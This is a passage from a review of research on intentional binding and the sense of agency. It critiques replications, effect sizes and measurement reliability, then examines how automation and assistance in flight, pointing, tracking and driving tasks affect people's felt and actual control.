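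Wiesing and Zimmermann's original explanation failed because constant delays didn't clearly reduce the drift towards the middle. They tentatively blame the hand tracking instead. Suzuki and colleagues used infrared cameras that can lose track of the fingers, which might have made the timing of the press less precise in both hand conditions.

The replication casts serious doubt on the claim that active and fake presses produce identical binding. It does not establish Wiesing and Zimmermann's further conclusion that intention, rather than causation, produces binding. A button press came before the tone in all three conditions, so they never compared a press that caused the tone with an event that only happened to precede it. In addition, participants moved a hand and felt it move only in the active condition, so the movement could have produced the extra binding. The NeuroBanter post concedes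 the same difference between conditions in the original study.

### Passive movements and predictable timing

An experimenter can separate movement from intention by pushing the participant's finger down. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*, did this and also tried to make every event equally predictable. The 2023 preprint describes an experiment with 43 people. A cross disappeared from a screen to signal that an event was coming. Participants then either pressed a key when they liked, had the experimenter push their finger down on it, or heard a tone. Another tone followed, and participants estimated the delay between the first event and this tone.

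Kong and colleagues found that people's estimates of the interval between a press and a tone were no shorter for voluntary presses than for passive ones. Both were shorter than estimates of the interval between two tones. A second experiment replaced the final tone with a visual effect, and overall the researchers found no sign that intention shortened the estimated interval. They attribute binding to sensory information from the movement and to people's ability to predict when it will happen.

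Kong and colleagues didn't preregister the study. They tested 24 people, found no difference between voluntary and passive presses, and then recruited more in case the sample had been too small. They acknowledge that adding participants after seeing the result rules out ordinary significance tests, so they relied on Bayesian ones. The experimenter also chose to make each passive press, so participants could still see it as an intentional act, though not their own.

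Kirsch, Kunde and Herbort (2019) had already found a similar result with the clock method. According to Kong and colleagues, the difference in judged time disappeared when passive movements were made as predictable as voluntary ones. Kong and colleagues object to the study's baseline, in which participants heard a single tone, because the number of events in an interval can affect how long it seems. This is a fair objection to the estimate of how much binding occurred, but it doesn't apply to the comparison between voluntary and passive movements, because a tone followed both.

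Two other experiments that Kong and colleagues discuss give more support to a role for intention. In 2015, Buehner repeated Haggard and colleagues' clock experiment but had a machine press the key with the participant's finger instead of using magnetic stimulation. Binding still occurred but was weaker than with a voluntary press. However, the passive presses were also less predictable, so intention may not explain the difference. Nolden, Haering and Kiesel (2012) controlled predictability and found binding at 600 milliseconds but not at 250. In their passive condition, though, the key popped up and lifted the finger, which doesn't feel like pressing it.

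### The same keypress with less felt agency

Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, kept the keypress but removed most of the participants' feeling of having caused anything. They first ran a conventional experiment on 40 people. In the agency condition, participants pressed a key and a white symbol on the screen turned yellow 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds later. In the baseline, the symbol appeared and changed colour without any keypress. Participants reproduced the interval, making it 149 milliseconds too short in the agency condition and 79 milliseconds too short in the baseline. This difference is the ordinary binding effect, with an effect size of 0.83. Participants' average rating of how responsible they felt for the change was 74 out of 100 in the agency condition and 11 in the baseline.

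A second experiment, with another 40 people, used a different baseline. Two symbols kept changing colour at random, participants pressed a key, and the symbols changed once more. This last change looked to participants as if it would have happened anyway, and they rated their responsibility for it at 26, compared with 79 in the agency condition. Yet the intervals they reproduced were too short by 143 milliseconds in the baseline and 131 in the agency condition, a small difference in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The effect size was −0.11, and a Bayes factor of 7.4 favoured the absence of binding. Gutzeit and colleagues had preregistered the experiment but planned the Bayesian analysis only after seeing the result.

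The keypress did trigger the last colour change in the baseline, although participants rarely felt that it had. Binding may therefore have depended on the real causal link rather than on the feeling of agency. Gutzeit and colleagues reply that nobody could have detected that link, because the delay varied and the symbols had been changing all along. They again found no difference in binding among the ten people with the lowest agency ratings in the baseline, who averaged 5 out of 100, but a group of ten is too small to settle the matter.

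Their preferred explanation is that people group events that belong together, such as the parts of a single trial, and judge them to be closer in time than they were. The less certain someone is about when an event happened, the more its perceived time shifts towards an event whose timing they are sure of. On this account, a keypress produces binding because people know precisely when they made it, and binding requires neither an intention nor a perceived cause.

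Other evidence indicates that irrelevant features of a task influence binding. Gutzeit and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Schwarz and Weller briefly changed the colour of the clock hand. People's time judgements moved towards the colour change, and a change at the right moment could even reverse the usual binding. *Examining the effect of Libet clock stimulus parameters on temporal binding* (Ivanof, Terhune and colleagues, 2021) reports from five experiments that the length of the clock hand and the markings on the clock make no significant difference to binding, but a faster hand increases it, even though the hand's speed doesn't change the participant's agency.

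Other researchers have tested whether binding comes from the motor system's prediction of an action's effect. Desantis, Hughes and Waszak (2012), in *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action*, found that binding was no stronger when participants could predict which effect their action would have. Ruess and colleagues (2020) found binding for effects that participants hadn't intended to produce.

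### What intention may still add

Some researchers accept that causation produces binding and argue that intention strengthens it. Shiloh, White and Buehner (2017), in *The Role of Causality in Temporal Binding*, tested this with a laser and a light sensor. When the beam reached the sensor, a red lamp came on 200 to 400 milliseconds later. Participants either let the beam through by raising a paddle with a hole in it or watched a rotating wheel with a hole let it through. In the control condition, they saw one lamp go off and another come on. They reproduced the interval each time.

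Shiloh and colleagues converted the reproductions to *z*-scores and analysed 26 people. Intervals were shorter with the paddle than with the wheel (*p* = 0.048), but the wheel and the control condition didn't differ significantly (*p* = 0.23). They then compared three models with a model in which condition made no difference:

| Model | Predicted order of judged intervals | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
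| Intention only | Paddle shorter than wheel, wheel equal to control | 44.6 |
| Causation only | Paddle equal to wheel, both shorter than control | 16.2 |
| Causation with an "intentional boost" | Paddle shorter than wheel, wheel shorter than control | 91.8 |

Shiloh and colleagues prefer the boost model, but the evidence for it is weak because its Bayes factor is only about twice that of the intention-only model. The control condition may not have worked well, since half the participants thought one lamp was to some degree causing the other. People also moved an arm only when they used the paddle, so movement could again explain the advantage.

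Shiloh and colleagues also cite Buehner's machine experiments as evidence of a boost from intention. Buehner saw a hint of one at the 500-millisecond delay in his first experiment but not in his second, and he concluded that intention had added nothing.

Results from children are consistent with the laser experiment. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* reports interval judgments by participants from about age six to adulthood. They judged intervals after their own action, after an experimenter's action and between events with no causal link. Both kinds of action shortened the judged interval, but the odds of a longer estimate were 1.26 times as high after the experimenter's action as after the participant's own. This modest difference has the same two possible sources, because participants moved only when the action was their own.

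A better test of intention would hold movement constant. In *Attribution of Intentional Causation Influences the Perception of Observed Movements*, people in a brain scanner watched movements that they took to be either intentional or unintentional. Their estimates of the interval averaged 542 and 560 milliseconds respectively. The difference was significant in a one-tailed test on 16 people (*p* = 0.036), but would not have reached the usual threshold in a two-tailed test. A similar experiment outside the scanner gave a somewhat stronger effect. If another person's intention did shorten the perceived interval, binding can occur in an observer who has no agency over the movement.

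If intention matters, free choice should strengthen binding, because a person who picks the action has more to intend. Gutzeit and colleagues cite an experiment by Barlas and Obhi (2013) that found this effect. In their own second experiment, they let participants choose any of four keys in some blocks, but this had no effect on the reproduced intervals. Free choice raised responsibility ratings by 13 points when people pressed keys for the randomly changing symbols, but not when they already felt in control.

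Hoerl and colleagues (2020) proposed, as Gutzeit and colleagues summarise it, that any two events people perceive as cause and effect seem closer together in time. Agency is a special case, in which the person's own action is the cause. The mechanism may be an internal pacemaker whose pulses the brain counts to judge duration. If the pacemaker slows down between a cause and its effect, fewer pulses accumulate and the interval seems shorter. Binding could then rise with the sense of agency, because someone who feels they caused an event perceives a causal link, but it would rise just as readily when a person watched an autopilot cause the event.

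Gutzeit and colleagues regard their results as evidence against this framework too, because participants felt far less responsible for the random colour changes but binding stayed the same. That conclusion depends on treating the responsibility rating as a measure of perceived causation. A person might believe the keypress had some influence on the symbols and still feel little responsibility for them.

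Other researchers continue to tie binding to the motor system. In *Motor beta oscillations contribute to the temporal binding effect*, Ulloa, Vastano and colleagues reanalysed EEG recordings from the 28 people who had estimated delays while watching a pictured hand. They examined the beta rhythm, an oscillation of 15 to 30 cycles per second that weakens when people move. On trials where it weakened less, participants judged the interval to be shorter. Ulloa and colleagues suggest that this reflects motor prediction. But participants made a voluntary movement on every trial, so the result can't show whether binding needs one. They also cite a study of imagined movement with a robotic grasp that found the opposite pattern, in which stronger binding went with greater weakening of the beta rhythm.

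On balance, the evidence is against using binding alone as a sign of intention. Most of the experiments that matched predictability or kept the movement constant found no contribution from intention, and those that did find one usually compared acting with watching. Wiesing and Zimmermann's three experiments are the best reason to consider the question still open. The measure is still popular. *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies* describes its relationship to agency as debated but still uses it, and Mariano and colleagues (2026) paired it with trial-by-trial ratings in 70 adults who switched on a virtual lightbulb.

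### How large the effect is

The meta-analysis by Tanaka and colleagues (2019) pooled studies of binding. For interval estimation, it gave an average effect of *d* = 0.30 with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.41, according to Gutzeit and colleagues. Kong and colleagues add that the size depends heavily on the baseline. The experiments above show the same dependence:

| Comparison | People | Extra shortening (ms) | Effect size |
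|---|---|---|---|
| Keypress against watching, Gutzeit and colleagues | 40 | 70 | 0.83 |
| Keypress with high against low felt agency, Gutzeit and colleagues | 40 | −12 | −0.11 |
| Active against no hand, Wiesing and Zimmermann | 26, 26, 26 | 37, 31, 33 | 0.67, 0.50, 0.49 |
| Active against fake hand, Wiesing and Zimmermann | 26, 26, 26 | 64, 36, 32 | 1.06, 0.61, 0.53 |

An effect of 0.30 is hard to detect with the sample sizes used in this field. If it is a within-participant effect, a study needs about 90 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Kong and colleagues' experiment had 43, a number based on an earlier study's effect of 0.59, which gives about a 50 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.30. A single null result is therefore weak evidence that intention adds nothing, and small studies that find binding will tend to overestimate its size.

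### Whether the measures agree

If interval judgements, sensory attenuation and ratings all reflected one sense of agency, people who scored high on one measure should score high on the others. Dewey and Knoblich tested this in 78 people, using the interval-reproduction and loudness tasks. Binding and attenuation didn't correlate significantly with each other, and neither correlated with the explicit ratings. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* also found no link between binding and the Sense of Agency Scale, but this is weaker evidence against a single sense of agency, because a questionnaire about general beliefs would be expected to relate only weakly to binding.

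Different measures of binding are also inconsistent with one another. Besides the mismatch between clock and interval-estimation scores that Siebertz and Jansen found, Tonn and colleagues (2021) found that the clock method's two shifts, action binding and effect binding, don't correlate. If a common agency process pulled the keypress and tone together, the two shifts should correlate. They may instead depend on separate factors, such as how precisely a person perceives their keypress and how precisely they hear the tone.

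Random error can also hide a real correlation. The expected correlation between two scores is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between people. If two binding scores have a true correlation of 0.70 but a reliability of 0.40 each, the expected observed correlation is 0.28. With 46 participants, the larger of Siebertz and Jansen's two samples, a correlation has to reach about 0.29 to be statistically significant, so a strong relation could easily go undetected.

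This explanation doesn't apply to comparisons between conditions, because averaging over a group removes much of the random error that weakens correlations between individuals. Gutzeit and colleagues changed the average responsibility rating by 53 points and saw no corresponding change in binding. Suzuki and colleagues also found higher agency ratings without stronger binding. These results are better evidence than the correlations that ratings and binding measure different things.

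### Why a robust group effect can rank people poorly

An experiment can reliably detect binding in a group's average even if its scores are of little use for assessing individuals. The average effect is easiest to detect when everyone shows about the same amount of binding, whereas ranking people requires large, stable differences between them. If every participant's true binding were exactly 40 milliseconds, a good experiment would find the effect every time, but any ranking of the participants would be entirely noise.

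Subtracting a baseline makes this worse. Some people give long estimates in every condition and others give short ones, and subtraction removes this stable difference while keeping the random error from both conditions. When the two conditions have similar spread and equal reliability, the reliability of the difference is

*r*(difference) = (*r*(condition) − *r*(between)) / (1 − *r*(between))

Here *r*(condition) is the reliability of the estimates in each condition and *r*(between) is the correlation between the two conditions. The means, standard deviations and effect size in Wiesing and Zimmermann's first experiment imply a correlation of about 0.84 between the active and fake conditions. Even if the average estimate in each condition had an excellent reliability of 0.90, the difference between them would have a reliability of only about 0.4. More than half of the variation in people's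 binding scores would be noise, even in an experiment with an effect size above 1.

Clock reports have a reliability of about 0.80 within a block, but the binding score, which is the difference between two blocks, can be much less reliable. If the two blocks correlated at 0.60, the score's reliability would be 0.50, and at 0.70 it would be 0.33. *Artificial vibrotactile feedback elicits neural correlates of sense of agency* states that it is unclear how reliably interval estimation measures agency.

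In Wiesing and Zimmermann's third experiment, estimates were on average 32 milliseconds shorter in the active condition than in the fake condition, but this difference varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of about 60 milliseconds. If the differences were normally distributed, roughly three in ten participants gave longer estimates when they acted than when they watched. Some of them may really perceive time that way, while others may have made a run of inaccurate guesses. To tell which, an experimenter would have to retest the same people and see whether their scores stayed the same.

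## Simulator and laboratory experiments on levels of automation

Experiments on automation mostly compare group averages, so the unreliability of individual scores matters less. But when a machine takes over a step of a task, it also changes how busy people are, how often they succeed and whether they move. Any of these changes could alter a time estimate or a rating.

### The flight simulator at ONERA

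Berberian and colleagues tested thirteen people from the laboratory who had no particular expertise in flying. Each completed four blocks of trials in random order, one for each level of automation. A green light and a short sound marked when the new heading took effect, and a message 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds later showed whether the conflict with the other aircraft was over. Participants estimated the delay between the sound and the message on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. The experimenters had told them that it could be anything from 1 to 2,999 milliseconds.

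Each block had nine trials, three at each delay. After each block, participants rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. Each participant gave 36 time estimates and four ratings, all of which measured felt agency rather than actual control.

Estimates lengthened with every step up in automation (partial eta squared = 0.69), and ratings fell (partial eta squared = 0.79). Berberian and colleagues also correlated each person's estimates with their ratings across the four levels. The average correlation was −0.84, which they took as support for using binding as an implicit measure of agency.

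At three of the four levels, participants pressed the same button and judged the same interval, so the press can't explain why their estimates differed. Berberian and colleagues think the estimates differed because choosing and setting the heading before the press adds to the sense of agency, which a simple comparison between predicted and actual effects wouldn't capture.

However, both measures also changed at a step that affected actual control very little. At the second level, the software chose the heading and the operator entered it with a scroll wheel. At the third, the software entered it too. An operator using the wheel could have entered a different heading, but the task was to enter the one on the display, and at both levels nothing happened until the operator pressed the button. Estimates still became longer and ratings lower at the third level. This suggests that the measures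 respond to how much people do, even when doing more gives them no more control over the outcome. Similarly, Pagliari and colleagues describe people feeling less agency when they ordered another person to act than when they acted themselves.

### Other explanations for the simulator result

Under full automation, participants did not press a button and instead judged the time from the green light and sound to the message. Comparing this level with the one below it therefore meant comparing watching with acting, and the lack of movement could explain the longer estimates under full automation. The experiment also had no baseline, so the estimates can be used only to rank the levels.

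Automation also left operators with less on their minds during the delay, because they had only watched instead of working out a heading. It made the result more certain too, since the software proposed headings that would avoid the conflict, whereas an operator's poor choice could leave it unresolved. People who are busy or anxious to know a result may judge time differently whether or not they feel in control.

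At the 750-millisecond delay, automation had no significant effect on the estimates. Berberian and colleagues propose that binding occurs in a "window of opportunity" that depends on the task. They compare this to food aversion in rats, which learn best when illness follows eating after a delay that fits normal digestion. A simpler explanation is that automation lengthened the estimates in proportion to the delay. If it added 10 per cent, the difference would be 75 milliseconds at the shortest delay and 225 at the longest. With only three estimates per person at each delay and level, the experiment could easily have missed the smaller difference. Either way, the pattern is the reverse of what Haggard and colleagues found with the clock, where binding had almost vanished at 650 milliseconds.

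The correlation of −0.84 is weaker evidence than it looks, because each person's coefficient rests on four points and both measures change steadily with the level of automation. For example, a participant who gave ratings of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and average estimates of 1,300, 1,350, 1,500 and 1,600 milliseconds would have a correlation of −0.98. The time the participant spent touching the controls would correlate with the ratings about as strongly, even though it isn't a measure of agency.

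Berberian and colleagues tested the correlation coefficients against zero, which is the wrong comparison. If a person's ratings never rise and their estimates never fall from one level of automation to the next, the correlation must be at least 0.33 in magnitude, even if only the level of automation connects the two. A better test would hold the level constant and check whether people give shorter estimates on trials where they feel more in control. That requires a rating after every trial, but Berberian and colleagues collected one per block.

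### Assisted pointing

In the same year, Coyle, Moore and colleagues tested a much smaller kind of help in *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions*. Participants moved a mouse pointer from the centre of a screen to whichever of two targets they liked. Software pulled the pointer towards the nearest target with a strength of 0 (no assistance), 3 (mild), 6 (medium) or 9 (high). At mild and medium strength, it pulled only while the mouse was moving, but at high strength the pointer carried on to the target even if the hand had stopped. A beep sounded 150, 400 or 700 milliseconds after the pointer hit the target, and participants estimated the delay. The analysis covered 24 people, who each made 36 estimates at every strength.

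Participants underestimated the delay by 17 milliseconds without help and by 16 with mild help, but overestimated it by 10 with medium help and by 5 with high help. Only the difference between mild and medium help was significant, whereas Coyle and colleagues had expected a gradual loss of agency. Participants' comments suggested that they had noticed even the mild help, so awareness of the help didn't by itself lengthen their estimates. Coyle and colleagues suggest that there may be a "tipping point" up to which a computer can help without reducing the user's sense of agency.

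The evidence for such a point is weak. The test across all four strengths only just reached significance (*p* = 0.05), and the step from mild to medium was 26 milliseconds. Coyle and colleagues read negative errors as high agency and positive errors as a loss of it, although an error of zero has no special meaning without a baseline. They didn't collect ratings of control either. Participants chose the target at every strength, and the software, which was designed to rarely mistake their choice, took over part of the movement. If binding followed control over that movement, high assistance should have produced the longest estimates, but it didn't.

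A later experiment by Kumar and Srinivasan suggests that binding also depends on whether the action succeeds. According to Limerick and colleagues, participants aimed at targets with a joystick that gave them low, medium or full control, and pulled a trigger. Binding weakened as the computer's share of the control grew, but only when participants missed. This is hard to reconcile with the mouse experiment, in which binding weakened even though every estimate followed a hit.

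### A computer that says when to act

Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021), in *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, varied who decided when to act. They divided 180 online participants into three groups. One group pressed a key whenever they liked and heard a tone. Another waited for the computer to alert them before pressing. For the last group, the computer triggered the tone. The tone came after 1,250 to 2,250 milliseconds, and participants reproduced the interval by pressing the space bar twice. They also kept either two or eight letters in memory throughout each trial, and answered correctly 95 per cent of the time with two letters and 77 per cent with eight.

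On average, people who acted freely judged the interval 29 milliseconds too short, those who acted after an alert judged it 31 milliseconds too long, and those who only watched judged it 84 milliseconds too long. The group that watched is a rough baseline, although its members also pressed no key before the tone. Compared with them, people who acted freely judged the interval 112 milliseconds shorter. The alert roughly halved this difference, even though the alerted group still caused every tone.

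The memory task affected only the alerted group, whose average error rose from 2 milliseconds with two letters to 61 with eight. Zanatto and colleagues suggest that the letters and the task competed for the same mental resources. Earlier research had found that mental load weakened binding when people acted entirely by themselves. A companion paper by the same three researchers, *Human-machine sense of agency*, used shorter delays of 500 to 1,500 milliseconds and also reports the strongest binding with less automation and a lighter load.

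In the alerted group, reproductions became shorter relative to the true delay as the delay increased. With the easy memory task, reproductions at long delays were shorter than the delay itself, which Zanatto and colleagues call binding. They put its start at 1,750 milliseconds in one passage and 2,000 in another, and they describe the differences between delays as significant but report *p*-values above 0.05. A slightly short reproduction isn't evidence of binding by itself, because people tend to shorten the longest intervals in any set.

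Zanatto and colleagues suggest the pattern occurs because a tone after a short delay seems closer to the computer's alert, while a tone after a long delay seems closer to the person's action. But the keypress always came between the alert and the tone, so the tone was closer to the keypress on every trial. They also advise designers to alert users about two seconds before they need to act, but the experiment can't support this because it varied the time between the keypress and the tone, not the time between the alert and the keypress.

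### When assistance makes people feel more in control

Assistance can have the opposite effect in continuous tasks, where people steer rather than press a single button. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), 17 students guided a moving dot into a square as fast as they could. Each press of the left or right key turned the dot by 10 degrees after a lag of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. On half of the trials, the computer carried out every command. On the others, once the dot was heading within 90 degrees of the square, the computer ignored any command that would turn it away. It ignored 32, 44 and 50 per cent of keypresses at the three lags, respectively. After each trial, students rated how much they had controlled the dot on a scale from 1 to 9.

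With a lag of 100 milliseconds, assistance made no difference to the ratings. At 400 and 700 milliseconds, students felt more in control when the computer ignored some of their commands, and they reached the square sooner and with fewer keypresses. Only one of them noticed what the computer was doing. The assistance had reduced their actual control, because once the dot was roughly on course they couldn't have steered it away from the square. They had no reason to find this out, because they all wanted to reach the square.

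Wen and colleagues attribute the higher ratings to better performance. In their statistical model, assistance had no direct effect on ratings (coefficient 0.00) and a small indirect effect through performance (0.13). They say the model fits the data very well, but a close fit was almost inevitable because the model included every path from the lag and the assistance to performance and ratings. They also acknowledge that the model can't establish causation, because they measured performance rather than manipulated it.

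Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, separated the effect of success from that of steering more clearly. Their participants guided a dot around obstacles to a target that switched unpredictably between white and blue, and its colour when the dot arrived determined whether the trial was a success. Successful and failed trials therefore felt almost identical until the end. Participants still reported more control over the dot when they had succeeded, which agrees with what Schreiner and colleagues found using false hits and misses. Oishi and colleagues conclude that people revise their sense of control after learning the result.

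Knowing about the help doesn't necessarily remove the effect. In work described in the 2015 paper, Metcalfe and Greene had people use a mouse to move a box and catch falling letters. In a "magic" condition, the game counted a catch when the box only came near a letter. Ratings of control rose with the score even when players knew that something else had improved it. According to the 2019 review by Wen and colleagues, another group repeated the dot experiment and found higher ratings even after telling participants about the assistance.

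But good performance doesn't fully compensate for a slow response. In the dot experiment, students with assistance and a 400-millisecond lag performed about as well as those without assistance and a 100-millisecond lag, but felt less in control. This fits cue integration, in which people judge their control from both the dot's response and the result, giving the response less weight when it lags.

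### How much help before felt control falls

Ueda and colleagues, in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, increased assistance in small steps. People used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably across the screen and changed its width. The computer corrected a fixed share of their error:

displayed error = (1 − *a*) × joystick error

Here *a* is the level of automation. At 0, the cursor showed exactly where the joystick pointed. At 0.33, the automation removed a third of the error, and at 1 it kept the cursor on the centre whatever the person did. Negative values made the error larger. Ueda and colleagues didn't tell participants about these adjustments. After each trial of about 17 seconds, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had controlled the cursor and how well they had performed.

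The experiments had 30 participants each. The results below compare felt control at each level with felt control when the computer corrected nothing:

| Level of automation | Experiment | Felt control compared with manual control |
|---|---|---|
| −66% | 1 | Lower |
| −33% | 1 | No significant difference |
| 33% | 1 | Higher |
| 66% | 1 | No significant difference |
| 80%, 85% and 90% | 2 | No significant difference |
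| 95% | 2 | Lower |
| 100% | 1 and 2 | Lower |

Only the 33 per cent level of automation raised felt control significantly above its level under manual control, and 90 per cent was the highest level tested at which felt control had not fallen significantly below the manual level. These comparisons support a more modest claim than Ueda and colleagues' summary, which is that the sense of agency grows with automation and begins to decline above 90 per cent. Ratings of performance, by contrast, were highest under full automation. People can evidently see that a task is going well and still feel that they aren't controlling it, at least when their movements have no effect.

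Ueda and colleagues think the comparator model explains why the sense of agency falls at very high levels of automation. The cursor stays on the target while the joystick wanders, and people notice that the cursor isn't following their hands. The researchers expect agency to start falling at a higher level of automation for machines whose responses are harder to predict, such as a tanker that takes a long time to turn. If so, operators would be slowest to notice a loss of control in the machines that are hardest to steer.

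In the example joystick recordings, people's own steering strayed further from the target as automation rose. This is probably because, under the formula, a 200-pixel error appears on the screen as 20 pixels at 90 per cent automation, so there is little to correct. If the assistance suddenly failed, the cursor would jump to where the joystick was pointing. Ueda and colleagues suggest that a small contribution from the operator may be enough to maintain the sense of agency. Their data support this, but an operator who feels as much in control as under manual steering may be much less prepared to take over.

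### Assisted driving

Studies of driving rely on ratings and questionnaires. Wen and colleagues note in a 2019 review that an interval estimate needs a gap between an action and its effect, which would be unnatural in a car and make it harder to drive. They describe a simulator study by Yun and colleagues in which software intervened in the steering only when the car was leaving the road. Drivers still reported less agency than when they drove manually. Wen and colleagues think this was because the drivers could easily feel the system intervene.

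Wen, Yun and colleagues (2021), in *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*, then tested assistance that did what the driver was about to do anyway. Nineteen men drove at about 60 kilometres per hour in a simulator until another car cut in 30 metres ahead and abruptly slowed down. In half of the 40 trials, the system began braking 100 milliseconds later, whereas a person takes about 700 milliseconds to reach the pedal. It braked for up to four seconds, even if the driver never touched the pedal. The drivers didn't know the system existed.

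Drivers rated their control over the car's speed equally highly with and without assistance, above 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 in every condition. They also thought they had driven better with assistance. After the system had stopped intervening, they kept a steadier speed, but their distance from the car in front was not significantly steadier. Wen and colleagues conclude that assistance need not reduce the sense of agency if it shares the driver's intention.

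Wen and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a difference as large as the one in their earlier driving study (*d* = 0.60), so they could have missed a smaller loss of felt control. More importantly, drivers had less control than they thought, because the car braked without them for the first few hundred milliseconds. A driver with a lorry close behind might have preferred to brake more gently, and the system would have overridden that choice. The experiment didn't include such a case, so the results don't show whether drivers feel in control because the machine does what they intend or because they don't notice it acting.

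The 2019 review also describes an experiment with a remotely operated construction machine in which the type of assistance affected operators' sense of agency. When the system blended an ideal path with the operator's own, performance improved and operators felt about as much in control as under manual operation. When it assisted with reaching the goal instead, their sense of agency dropped sharply. A good result evidently did not preserve the sense of agency when the machine's movements no longer matched the operator's.

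Other driving studies measured behaviour instead of feeling. The 2021 paper describes one that compared automatic emergency brakes of different sensitivity. Drivers whose system missed half of the dangers were the most engaged and completed the course without a collision. Many drivers with more sensitive systems crashed because they reacted too late to a danger the system hadn't detected. An assistance system can thus leave drivers less able to intervene, whether or not their ratings change.

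### Why the two sets of results differ

The experiments disagree about whether more automation weakens the sense of agency, but they also gave people different kinds of help and measured different things:

| Experiment | What the machine took over | Could people tell? | Measure of felt agency | Result with more help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berberian and colleagues | Choosing, setting and engaging a heading | Yes | Ratings and interval estimates | Lower ratings, longer estimates |
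| Coyle and colleagues | Part of a pointer's movement | Yes, judging by their comments | Interval estimates | Longer from medium strength on |
| Zanatto and colleagues | Deciding when to act, then acting | Yes | Interval reproduction | Longer |
| Wen and colleagues, dot | Filtering out wrong commands | One of 17 noticed | Ratings | Higher at long lags |
| Ueda and colleagues | Correcting tracking errors | No announcement | Ratings | Higher at 33%, lower from 95% |
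| Wen and colleagues, braking | The first part of an emergency stop | No announcement | Ratings | No change |

Neither the choice of measure nor people's awareness of the help can fully explain the mixed results. Interval judgements lengthened with automation in every study that used them, and only ratings ever indicated more agency. But in the ONERA simulator, ratings fell as interval judgements lengthened. In the dot task, people who knew about the help still felt more in control with it.

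The most plausible explanation is that "level of automation" covers two different changes. In the flight simulator, the machine took over decisions and actions, leaving people with less to do. In the dot and tracking tasks, people kept steering while the machine corrected their mistakes. The corrections served people's own goal, and people saw a better result with little evidence that the machine had produced it. When the machine did everything in the tracking task, people felt less in control there too, so the two sets of experiments agree about full automation.

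Choosing an action seems to affect the sense of agency even in continuous tasks. *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency* (2017) reports three experiments in which people had to coordinate their movements with what they saw in a dynamic environment. Making it harder to choose the right action consistently lowered their judgements of agency. Assistance that makes the choice easier might therefore strengthen the sense of agency, while automation that removes the choice would weaken it. An experiment could test this by varying who makes the decision independently of how well the task goes, and collecting an agency rating and an interval estimate after each trial.

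Learning may affect interval estimates in such an experiment. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard, 2025) reports four experiments in which people learned from feedback when to act. Binding weakened as they learned, though only when the feedback was imprecise but stable and the outcome whose timing they judged was irrelevant to what they were learning. If this also happens in simulators, operators might show less binding as they master a system and gain more actual control over it. Berberian and colleagues reduced this problem by randomizing the order of their blocks, but learning could still distort a comparison between novices and experienced pilots.

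Binding may also work differently when the machine seems more like a partner than a tool. In an experiment by Obhi and Hall, described by Limerick and colleagues, people shared a simple key-pressing task with a hidden partner. Binding occurred with a human partner regardless of who had caused the tone, but not with a computer partner, even when participants knew they had caused the tone themselves. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) reports that, in joint physical tasks, binding reflected the sense of agency in pairs of people but not in human-computer pairs. This finding directly challenges the practice of treating a shorter interval estimate as a sign of more agency whenever someone works with a machine.

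*Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (2026) argues that the standard measures concentrate on bodily actions and their outcomes and neglect decisions, which are mental actions. The experiments on automation partly support this. The interval that participants estimate begins at a keypress, and in most of the continuous tasks they had no real decision to make, because everyone wanted the dot in the square or the cursor on the target. The flight simulator experiment varied who made the decision, and estimates changed when the software took it over. But they changed again when the software took over the scroll wheel, so a longer estimate can't show whether an operator has lost the decision or the physical action.

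### Announcing what the system will do next

If operators lose their sense of agency because they can't follow the machine, telling them what the machine is about to do might restore that sense. Le Goff, Rey and colleagues, in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies* (2018), tested this idea in two experiments with an aircraft supervision task in which the system displayed messages about its next action. They report that these messages made people more willing to accept the system and improved their performance. They conclude that the approach could also help supervisors maintain a strong sense of control.

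Acceptance and performance are different from both felt and actual control. People may accept a system because they trust it, even when they shouldn't. The improvement in performance is more encouraging because it suggests that people used the information, but they could have performed better just by knowing what to expect, without controlling what the system did.

An announcement could strengthen the operator's feeling of control in two ways. It puts a matching thought in the operator's mind just before the event, which, on Wegner's theory, would strengthen the feeling without changing who controls the aircraft. If it comes early enough, it also lets the operator judge the plan and stop it. The operator then gains actual control, so a stronger feeling of control is more justified.

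The improvements in acceptance and performance that Le Goff and colleagues found could occur whether the messages gave operators more control or only a stronger feeling of it. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter could have the system announce some actions too late for the operator to intervene, and occasionally announce a bad action early enough to stop. If late messages raised felt control as much as early ones, the increase would not reflect a greater ability to intervene. If operators who received early messages stopped more of the bad actions, they would have gained real control, regardless of how much control they reported feeling.

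Nakashima and Kumada (2020), in *Explicit Sense of Agency in an Automatic Control Situation*, say it is important to study how people can maintain a sense of agency "(illusorily)" while an automatic system is in control. They reason that many such systems still need a person to do part of the work, and that an operator who feels involved may pay more attention. Ratings of felt control don't measure whether that attention leads to better interventions.

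## Experiments in which a machine advises and a person decides

Decision-support software recommends an action but can't carry it out. The person still presses the button and can press a different one, so in that sense they have as much control over the outcome as they would without the software. The advice may still change what they decide, and a drone operator who fires whenever the computer recommends it contributes little beyond the keypress. Psychologists at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels have used simulated drone attacks to test whether advice also weakens Belgian cadets' sense that their decisions are their own.

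### Cadets at a radar screen

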